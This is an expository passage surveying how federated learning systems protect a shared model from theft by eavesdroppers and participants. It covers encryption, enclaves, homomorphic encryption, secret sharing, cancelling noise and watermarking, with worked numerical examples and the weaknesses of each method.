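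Because a participant is one of the endpoints, TLS delivers the broadcast to it intact and protects the broadcast from everyone else in transit. TLS can also require participants to prove their identity, which helps the learner keep strangers out of a federation of hospitals, but it cannot control what a hospital does with a file after decrypting it.

So Maity and Chakrabarti's result matters mostly where encryption is missing or has failed. Sending changes is a sensible precaution there because it adds no overhead.

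TLS doesn't hide the size of a message unless the sender pads it. An update of 4 megabytes suggests a network with about one million 32-bit parameters. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used such clues to identify the kind of network that devices were training over encrypted Wi-Fi. They recorded the sizes and timing of packets at the access point for four to five minutes at a time, and trained a classifier to tell convolutional networks, common for pictures, from recurrent ones, common for sequences. On a score that counts both missed and false identifications, the classifier reached over 98 per cent when all the traffic came from known kinds of network, and up to 91 per cent when some might have come from other kinds.

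The test used only three client devices, each with a fixed hardware address and training one model at a time. *FLINT* (2026) describes a similar attack on 5G signals. Neither attack recovers any parameters, but knowing the architecture would help someone copy the finished model by querying it.

### Radio links that carry plain numbers

Radio makes interception easier because, as *Asymptotically Optimal Secure Aggregation for Wireless Federated Learning with Multiple Servers* (2025) points out, every receiver in range picks up the signal, whereas a cable leads to a particular destination. Encryption solves this for digital messages but is harder to apply in over-the-air computation, where all devices transmit at once and the strength of each signal represents a number. The signals add up on the way, so the server receives the sum directly and needs no separate channel for each device.

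An eavesdropper elsewhere also receives a sum, but it is distorted because the signals arrive at different strengths and out of sync. Nordlund, Maßny and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure Over-the-Air Computation Against Multiple Eavesdroppers using Correlated Artificial Noise* that this distortion protects considerably against a single eavesdropper, but that most of the protection disappears when several combine what they receive.

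They propose adding noise that cancels only at the server. Suppose two phones want to send 1 and 3. The first adds 10 and the second subtracts 10, so they send 11 and −7, and the server still receives the sum, 4. An eavesdropper who hears the second phone at half strength receives 11 − 3.5 = 7.5. If the phones had swapped the signs, the eavesdropper would have received −2.5. The masks in secure aggregation cancel in the same way, but here the cancellation depends on the listener's location.

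Kherani and Mitra (2025), in *ModShift*, assume an eavesdropper on every uplink, and call Maity and Chakrabarti's single tapped link "very constrained". In their scheme, each participant adds the same amount to all its changes and tells the server that amount over a secret channel. In one version, the participant subtracts the average of its changes, so a participant with changes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 publicly sends 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and secretly sends 0.3. Changes of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.0 would have produced the same public message, so the eavesdropper can't tell which changes were real, even with perfect reception.

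They tested this on a linear model with 60 parameters and 100 participants. The eavesdropper started from the same point as the server, but its copy ended up well away from the server's model. Ordinary random noise, which the participants also shared with the server, hid the model less well at the levels tested and required 60 secret numbers per update instead of one.

But the scheme hides very little. Every shift moves all the parameters by the same amount, so apart from radio noise, every parameter in the eavesdropper's final copy is off by the same unknown number. One labelled record could be enough to find that number. For example, if the record's features add up to 5 and the copy's prediction is 30 too low, every parameter is 6 too low. Kherani and Mitra didn't test an eavesdropper with data of its own.

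A later version, *Block ModShift*, varies the shifts over time so that the eavesdropper can't exploit links between successive updates. Kherani and Mitra (2026) found that some of the original shifts might hardly affect a classifier of handwritten digits, so in *MaxModShift* they make the shifts as large as a limit on transmission power allows. The new shifts misled the eavesdropper more while using 24 per cent of the power. They still all point in one direction, which is fixed before training, so a labelled record would expose them too.

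All three schemes also need a secret channel. If the updates are digital, a participant could use that channel to agree on an encryption key and then encrypt everything, so the shifts make most sense for analogue signals. Kherani and Mitra designed the schemes to keep the model accurate for the participants as well as the server, and a participant who wants to steal the model receives it without any shift.

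## Encrypting, degrading or marking what participants receive, 2019 to 2026

Encrypting the connection can't protect a model from participants, because they decrypt every broadcast to train from it. To guard against its own participants, a learner can have them train a model they can't read, send them a readable copy that works badly, or send a good copy with a mark that helps prove theft later. Unlike decoy broadcasts, these methods don't depend on the thief choosing the wrong copy.

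### Enclaves on participants' machines

An enclave is a sealed area of a processor and its memory. The processor keeps everything in that memory encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It can also sign a fingerprint of the program inside, which lets someone elsewhere check what is running. Engineers call this check attestation. By 2019 researchers had outlined how a learner could use it to hide its broadcasts:

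1. The participant loads the agreed training program into an enclave on its own device.
2. The processor signs a fingerprint of the program, and the learner compares it with the one it expects.
3. The learner encrypts the broadcast so that only this enclave can decrypt it.
4. The program trains on the participant's data inside the enclave, encrypts the update and sends it back.

The participant handles only encrypted messages. The researchers expected problems on phones because many had no suitable enclave, or had one too weak for training.

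Early enclave systems ran short of memory. PPFL, a 2021 system for phones designed to stop leaks of training data, used enclaves on both the phones and the server. *Voltran* (2024) explains that PPFL trained the network one layer at a time to get around the memory limit. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) points out that the learner therefore had to send the layers separately and train each until it converged.

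Other systems seal only the most sensitive part of the network. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) describes one of them, Pelta, which hides critical parameters in the participant's enclave. This makes it harder for the participant to design inputs that fool the model. Sealing only part of the network would be a weaker defence against theft, because a thief may be able to rebuild the missing part, as Li and colleagues found in split federated learning.

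Organisations can use servers, which have more memory than phones. Intel's OpenFL, for example, runs enclaves at participants' sites to protect the model as intellectual property, according to Daly and colleagues.

NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a newer system for owners who must protect a model from every participant. It is still a technical preview. The whole training program runs in an encrypted virtual machine at the participant's site, and the protection extends to the graphics processor. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* explains how it starts:

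1. The project's administrator builds the virtual machine on a trusted computer, encrypts its main disk and sends it to, say, a hospital.
2. The hospital starts it. The processor takes a fingerprint of the firmware, the core of the operating system and a small start-up program.
3. The start-up program sends the fingerprint to a separate key service, which releases the key to the disk only if the fingerprint is the expected one.
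4. A further check covers the graphics processor, and then training begins. The software repeats its checks periodically.

The hospital can't log in to the machine, and only the project's administrator can download the trained model.

The start-up program closes a gap in ordinary enclaves of this type. By default, the processor's fingerprint covers only the early stages of start-up, not the training program on the disk. Without the extra step, a hospital could add a line to the training program that copied out the parameters, and the machine would still pass the check.

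The hospital may still be able to obtain the model's exact parameters. It can read the training program's log, so the approved program must never write parameters there. NVIDIA also lists as risks bugs in the training program, copies of the model saved to the hospital's disk, and side channels, which are clues such as timing or power consumption. A participant is well placed to look for such clues because it owns the machine and can experiment on it for as long as it likes.

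Google's new system for Gboard avoids this risk because its enclaves are on Google's own servers. Google publishes the training program but can load parameters at run time without publishing them. Daly and colleagues used the system to train an English model in three weeks, compared with two months for the previous model, and the new model did about as well on typing speed and corrections. Their largest model so far has 10 million parameters. Hospitals may refuse to upload their records to such a system, even in encrypted form.

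### Arithmetic on encrypted parameters

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The learner encrypts the parameters with a key that only it holds, and the participant computes an encrypted update from them.

In the earlier example, the average stay at clinic A is 4 days. Its training step replaces w with w − 0.5(w − 4), which is 0.5w + 2. The clinic can halve the encrypted w, add 2 and return the result without learning that w was 2 or that the answer is 3. Clinic B returns an encrypted 0.5w + 4. The server averages the two answers while they are still encrypted, again weighting them by each clinic's share of the records. The learner decrypts only this average, 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5. If it decrypted A's answer separately, it could work out A's average stay, so the system needs a safeguard that forces averaging before decryption.

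This example uses only addition and multiplication. Neural networks also need comparisons, such as checking whether a number is positive, which are much harder to carry out under encryption. According to *FuSeFL*, homomorphic encryption often slows training by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold slowdown would stretch a one-minute round to about 17 hours. Kwon and Choi object that much of this work falls on the participants' own devices.

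The encryption protects the model only from parties without the key. In *EIFL*, the participants don't trust the server. They send it masked models, it adds them up, and they finish the calculation themselves, which gives them the new model without revealing it to the server. They also check that the server hasn't altered the result. This suits companies that own a model jointly and hire someone else to run the server, but every participant has a readable copy after each round.

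### Splitting each parameter into shares

Secret sharing divides a number into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. Suppose a parameter is 37 and arithmetic wraps round at 10,000, as in the earlier example of secure aggregation. The learner draws a random number, 8,412, as the first share. The second share is 37 − 8,412, which wraps to 1,625. Each share looks random, but they add up to 10,037, which wraps to 37.

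The two holders can add shared numbers without talking to each other. If a second parameter, 5, has the shares 2,600 and 7,405, the first holder adds 8,412 and 2,600 to get 1,012, and the second adds 1,625 and 7,405 to get 9,030. These are shares of 42, the sum of the two parameters.

Multiplication takes more work. Suppose the holders have shares of x = 6 and y = 7. They also need shares of two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance, such as a = 4, b = 10 and c = 40. They reveal x − a = 2 and y − b = −3 to each other, which gives nothing away because neither of them knows a or b. Then

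xy = (2 × −3) + (−3 × a) + (2 × b) + c = −6 − 12 + 20 + 40 = 42.

Each holder can compute its share of this sum from its shares of a, b and c. Training a network takes a huge number of multiplications, so the holders have to exchange a lot of data.

*FuSeFL* applies this to pairs of participants:

1. Two servers each hold one share of every parameter. The first server sends its share to one member of each pair, and the second server sends its share to the other member.
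2. The two participants also split their data into shares and train the model together without seeing it.
3. Each participant returns its share of the result to the server that supplied it.
4. Each server averages the shares it receives, and the next round begins with new pairs.

The system in *FuSeFL* builds on AriaNN, an earlier method in which the server holds one share of the model and trains with every participant. *FuSeFL* reports that training with 16,000 participants was up to 13.6 times as fast as with AriaNN's federated version, although communication took about twice as long. In a handwritten-digit test with 16 participants, a small network reached 97.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.0 per cent when AriaNN trained it on undivided data. All the speed comparisons are with other encrypted systems, so they don't show how much slower the method is than ordinary federated training.

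### What happens if participants combine their shares

*FuSeFL* assumes that the members of a pair can't cooperate, because a trusted server passes messages between them and hides who they are. It also claims that cooperation between members of different pairs is harmless. But in the procedure as described, every pair seems to receive the same two shares. A participant holding 8,412 and a participant in another pair holding 1,625 could then add their shares to recover the parameter. If the servers assigned the shares at random in each round, two cooperating participants would receive different shares about half the time and have a 97 per cent chance of recovering the model at least once in five rounds.

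The servers could prevent this by making new shares for each pair, adding a random number to one share and subtracting it from the other. Only the two members of a pair could then combine their shares. But if ten of 1,000 participants cooperated and the pairing was random, at least two of them would land in the same pair in about 4 per cent of rounds, and almost certainly at least once within 100 rounds. They wouldn't need to know who was paired with whom, because they could try all 45 combinations of two shares and see which produced a working model. The system tries to avoid pairing participants with known links, such as a common owner, but a thief would hide those links.

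In AriaNN's federated version, no group of participants can rebuild the model, because they all hold the same share and the server keeps the other. However, the server has to help every participant train. With 128 participants, it stores 128 local models as well as the shared one, while a server in the newer system stores 64. The newer system is faster because participants take over the server's part in training, but this also means that participants between them hold both shares.

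### Training in which no participant holds every layer

A learner can also divide the model by layers. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider strangers who pool their computers to train a large language model and share the income from it. Each computer holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. A thief could still collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every group of layers.

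Their defence changes the layers over time so that pieces saved at different moments don't fit together. For example, if one computer multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, an input of 1 gives 30. The first computer then doubles its number to 12 while the second halves its number to 2.5. Next they use a factor of 3, which gives 36 and about 0.83. The output is still 30 after each change, but a thief who combines the 6 saved at the start with the 0.83 saved at the end has a model that gives about 5 instead of 30.

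In a real network, the factor is a random matrix. For Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this matrix has 2,048 × 2,048 (about 4.2 million) entries. The computers discard each matrix after use, and newcomers have to wait so that nobody can rejoin before the layers have changed again.

In simulations on a single machine, this added 1.6 per cent to training time and left the final error of three GPT-2 models almost unchanged. Long and colleagues also tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Training it back to a useful standard took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train one from scratch, so a thief could still save up to 40 per cent.

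A thief who can get the same text processed at two different times can steal the model with less effort. In the example above, the first computer turns an input of 1 into 12 at one moment and 36 at another, which reveals the factor of 3. The same reasoning works for matrices. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but acknowledge that with it, theft would take almost no effort.

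The protection also depends on the thief controlling few of the computers. By their approximate formula, doubling the thief's share of the computers makes success about 256 times as likely if the model is divided into eight groups of layers.

This method would need changes before a federation of hospitals could use it. Its participants contribute computing power, and the training data can be public. A hospital that sent its patients' records through layers on other people's computers would give up the main benefit of federated learning. Nobody ends up with a complete model, so a learner that wanted one would have to assemble the layers itself.

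### Adding noise that cancels

The learner can avoid most of this machinery by sending participants a damaged copy of the model. In *SentinelFL*, Kwon and Choi divide each round's participants into two equal groups. They add random noise to the network's first layer in one group's copy and subtract the same noise from that layer in the other group's copy.

Suppose a parameter is 4, the best value for every participant's data is 5, and the noise is 10. One group receives 14 and the other −6. With a learning rate of 0.5, one training step takes them to 9.5 and −0.5. These average 4.5, the same as a step from the clean value of 4. In a neural network the noise doesn't cancel exactly, because the updates don't vary linearly with the parameters.

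The server chooses the noise by trial. It increases the noise until a noisy copy is about 1.8 times less likely than a clean one to classify at least 60 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Then it draws new noise until both groups' copies score below 60 per cent. (Kwon and Choi call the setting for this ε, as in differential privacy, but here a higher ε means more noise and better protection for the model.)

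The server also keeps a separate model for the learner. To steady this model against the noise, the server averages 20 copies of its previous version with the ten participants' updates each round. If all 30 carry equal weight, the learner's model moves only a third of the way towards the new updates each time.

Kwon and Choi tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, over 20 rounds. The learner's model was about as accurate as without the defence, while the participants' copies stayed below the 60 per cent limit. The participants did no extra work, but the repeated tests slowed the server.

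The 60 per cent limit applies to the copy that the participant receives, and several simple methods might improve on it:

- **Saving an early copy.** The server adds noise only from the fourth round, so anyone who takes part earlier receives a clean copy. That copy would be less accurate than the final model, but perhaps still useful on a task as easy as reading digits.
- **Training the noise away.** In the example with one parameter, the copy that starts at 14 is within 0.01 of the best value after ten steps. The participants in the experiment trained on their own data ten times over in each round, so the copy they held afterwards may have been much better than the one they received.
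- **Replacing the noisy layer.** The first layer has 32 filters with nine weights each, or 288 weights in all, and the later layers arrive without noise. A participant could train a new first layer and keep the rest, much as the thief in Li and colleagues' experiments replaced missing layers.
- **Cooperating with another participant.** One holds w + noise and the other holds w − noise, so the average of their copies is exactly w. If both are among the ten in a round and the server splits the ten at random, the chance that they are in opposite groups is 5 in 9.

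Kwon and Choi report no tests of these attacks. The attack by two cooperating participants needs no training data and almost no computation, so the method seems unsafe wherever one thief can control two accounts.

### Sending a reduced stand-in

A learner that already owns a large model may only want participants to adapt it to their data. In offsite-tuning, a method from 2023, the owner sends participants a few layers to train and a compressed imitation of the other layers, instead of the full model. Participants need the imitation because they can't train the real layers without something that behaves like the rest of the network. They return the trained layers, and the owner puts them into the full model. Later versions have many participants train the same layers and average the results.

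Suppose a model has 24 layers. The owner might send the first two and the last two for training, along with 8 of the 20 middle layers as a stand-in for all 20. A thief would then have 12 of the 24 layers. Because everyone receives the same stand-in, thieves who cooperate would gain no more layers, but they could improve the stand-in by training it on their pooled data.

The owner has to make the imitation good enough that the trained layers work well in the full model, but not so good that a thief can simply use the imitation instead. The method also requires a valuable model at the start, because a federation that trains a model from scratch has no private middle layers to hold back.

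### Marking a model to prove ownership

The third response is to let participants have a good copy of the model but hide a mark in it that the learner can later find in a stolen version.

One kind of mark is a set of trigger inputs with secret, deliberately odd answers. WAFFLE (2021) was the first such scheme for federated learning, according to *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2025). After each round of averaging, the server trains the model a little more on trigger pictures until it gives the chosen answers. WAFFLE creates these pictures without the participants' data, which the server doesn't have.

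If the learner later suspects that a product contains its model, it submits the triggers to that product. With 100 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model would give the secret answer about ten times. If the product gives that answer 90 times, coincidence is very unlikely. The learner can run this test through an ordinary prediction service, without seeing the suspect model's parameters.

The other kind of mark is in the parameters. The learner chooses secret combinations of a layer's weights and trains the model so that the sign of each combination encodes one bit of a signature, positive for 1 and negative for 0. To read the signature, the learner needs the suspect model's parameters, which a thief who only sells predictions won't provide.

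Tang, Dai and colleagues use both kinds of mark in split federated learning. The server writes a signature into its own layers, while participants add trigger examples to their training data. In most tests, the researchers detected over 95 per cent of the marks.

### Marks that identify who leaked

If every participant receives the same mark, it can prove where a stolen model came from but not who leaked it. To identify the leaker, the learner can send each participant a slightly different copy. FedTracker combines a shared set of triggers, which establish that the model belongs to the learner, with a separate signature that identifies each participant. Twenty bits are enough for about a million different signatures, though a practical scheme would use more to tolerate errors.

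In a small example, a layer has two weights, and the learner's secret combinations are (first weight + 2 × second weight) and (second weight − first weight).

| Copy | Weights | First combination | Second combination | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1, 0 |
| Hospital B | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1, 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.225, 0.175 | 0.575 | −0.05 | 1, 0 |

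If the hospitals cooperate and leak the average of their copies, the signature points only to A. With a longer signature, the average would probably match neither hospital exactly, and the learner would have to work out which mixture of copies produced it. The hospitals can hide who leaked the model more easily than whose model it is, because averaging would preserve the parts of the signature that A and B share and any triggers that every copy contains.

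*FLClear* describes a way for participants to add their own marks to the model. Each participant chooses a recognisable picture and a secret list of numbers. The network normally takes in a picture and produces one score per class. The method also runs the same weights in reverse, from scores to picture, and trains them so that the secret numbers produce the chosen picture. To prove that it contributed, a participant runs the model in reverse on its secret numbers and shows the resulting picture.

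The aim is to protect participants from a server that claims the model as its own. The one shared model contains all the participants' pictures, so a leaked copy has everyone's mark and doesn't show who leaked it.

Participants can also prove that they took part in training without putting a mark in the model. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which participants create a shared digital signature during training, and any of them can later prove its involvement without giving its name. This added 0.97 seconds to each round. Because the system keeps participants anonymous, it does not help identify a thief among them.

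### Attempts to remove a mark

A thief will try to remove a mark without ruining the model. The tests in *FLClear* covered the usual methods, using four collections of pictures. They measured how closely the recovered picture resembled the original, on a scale where 1 means identical:

- **Pruning** deletes the least important weights. Deleting up to 60 per cent of them had almost no effect on the mark. At 80 per cent the mark deteriorated sharply, but so did the model's accuracy.
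- **Further training** for 30 rounds changed the mark only slightly.
- **Rounding** the weights left the mark clear as long as each weight kept more than 4 bits.
- **Overwriting** means adding a new mark on top. The thief's picture always came out less clearly than the genuine one.

In examples of these attacks, similarity was between 0.95 and nearly 1 for handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.80 for pictures of clothing. Attempts to forge someone else's mark failed. The marks also reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy stayed between 91.2 and 91.6 per cent even when the researchers gave the mark a hundred times as much weight in training.

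These results apply to thieves who change a single copy. They don't cover averaging copies with different signatures, which can't happen with this method because every participant receives the same model. İşler and colleagues are more cautious about watermarks in general, noting that they can reduce accuracy, that enough noise can make them undetectable, and that the parties to a dispute need a third party they both trust.

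A mark also can't help until the learner finds the stolen copy. The learner can test a stolen model that a company sells, but may never get to test one that a hospital uses internally, or a stolen filter that a spammer studies to learn what gets past it. *FuSeFL* raises this objection for medicine and finance, where rules may require a learner to prevent misuse in advance. Even when the learner finds a copy, the mark proves only where the copy came from. If the agreement let participants keep the model, the learner also has to prove that someone broke the terms.

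### How the methods compare

| Method | What one thief gets | Main cost | Effect on the learner's model | What cooperating thieves gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves at participants' sites | Nothing readable, or everything if the enclave fails | Suitable hardware and locked-down machines | None expected | Little, but one broken enclave is enough |
| Homomorphic encryption, with the key held by the learner | Nothing readable | Training slower by orders of magnitude | Depends on how well encrypted arithmetic can imitate the network | Nothing |
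| Shares held by pairs of participants | Random-looking numbers | Slow training and heavy communication | Small loss in tests on digits | The whole model, if they hold matching shares |
| Layers that change over time | Some of the layers | 1.6% more training time in simulations | Almost none | The whole model, if they hold every layer at nearly the same time |
| Noise that cancels | A copy below 60% accuracy on digits, before any repair | Extra tests on the server | Little in tests on digits | The clean model, if they come from opposite groups |
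| Reduced stand-in | Some real layers and an imitation of the rest | Building the imitation | Some loss, depending on the imitation | More data for improving the stand-in |
| Marks | A good copy | A little extra training | Little | A better chance of hiding who leaked it |

Cooperation is a bigger problem among phones than among hospitals, because one thief with ten phones counts as ten cooperating participants and doesn't have to trust anyone. Cancelling noise and paired shares are therefore poor choices for phones unless the learner can tell which ones belong to the same person. Among five hospitals, cooperation takes an agreement between two institutions, and each risks being exposed by the other.

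The methods that keep the model unreadable also fail differently from the others. Someone who breaks into an enclave gets the whole model, and the learner may not notice. If the learner marked the model before encrypting the broadcast, the stolen copy would still carry the mark. Marking adds little extra work, so the learner can use both an enclave and a mark.
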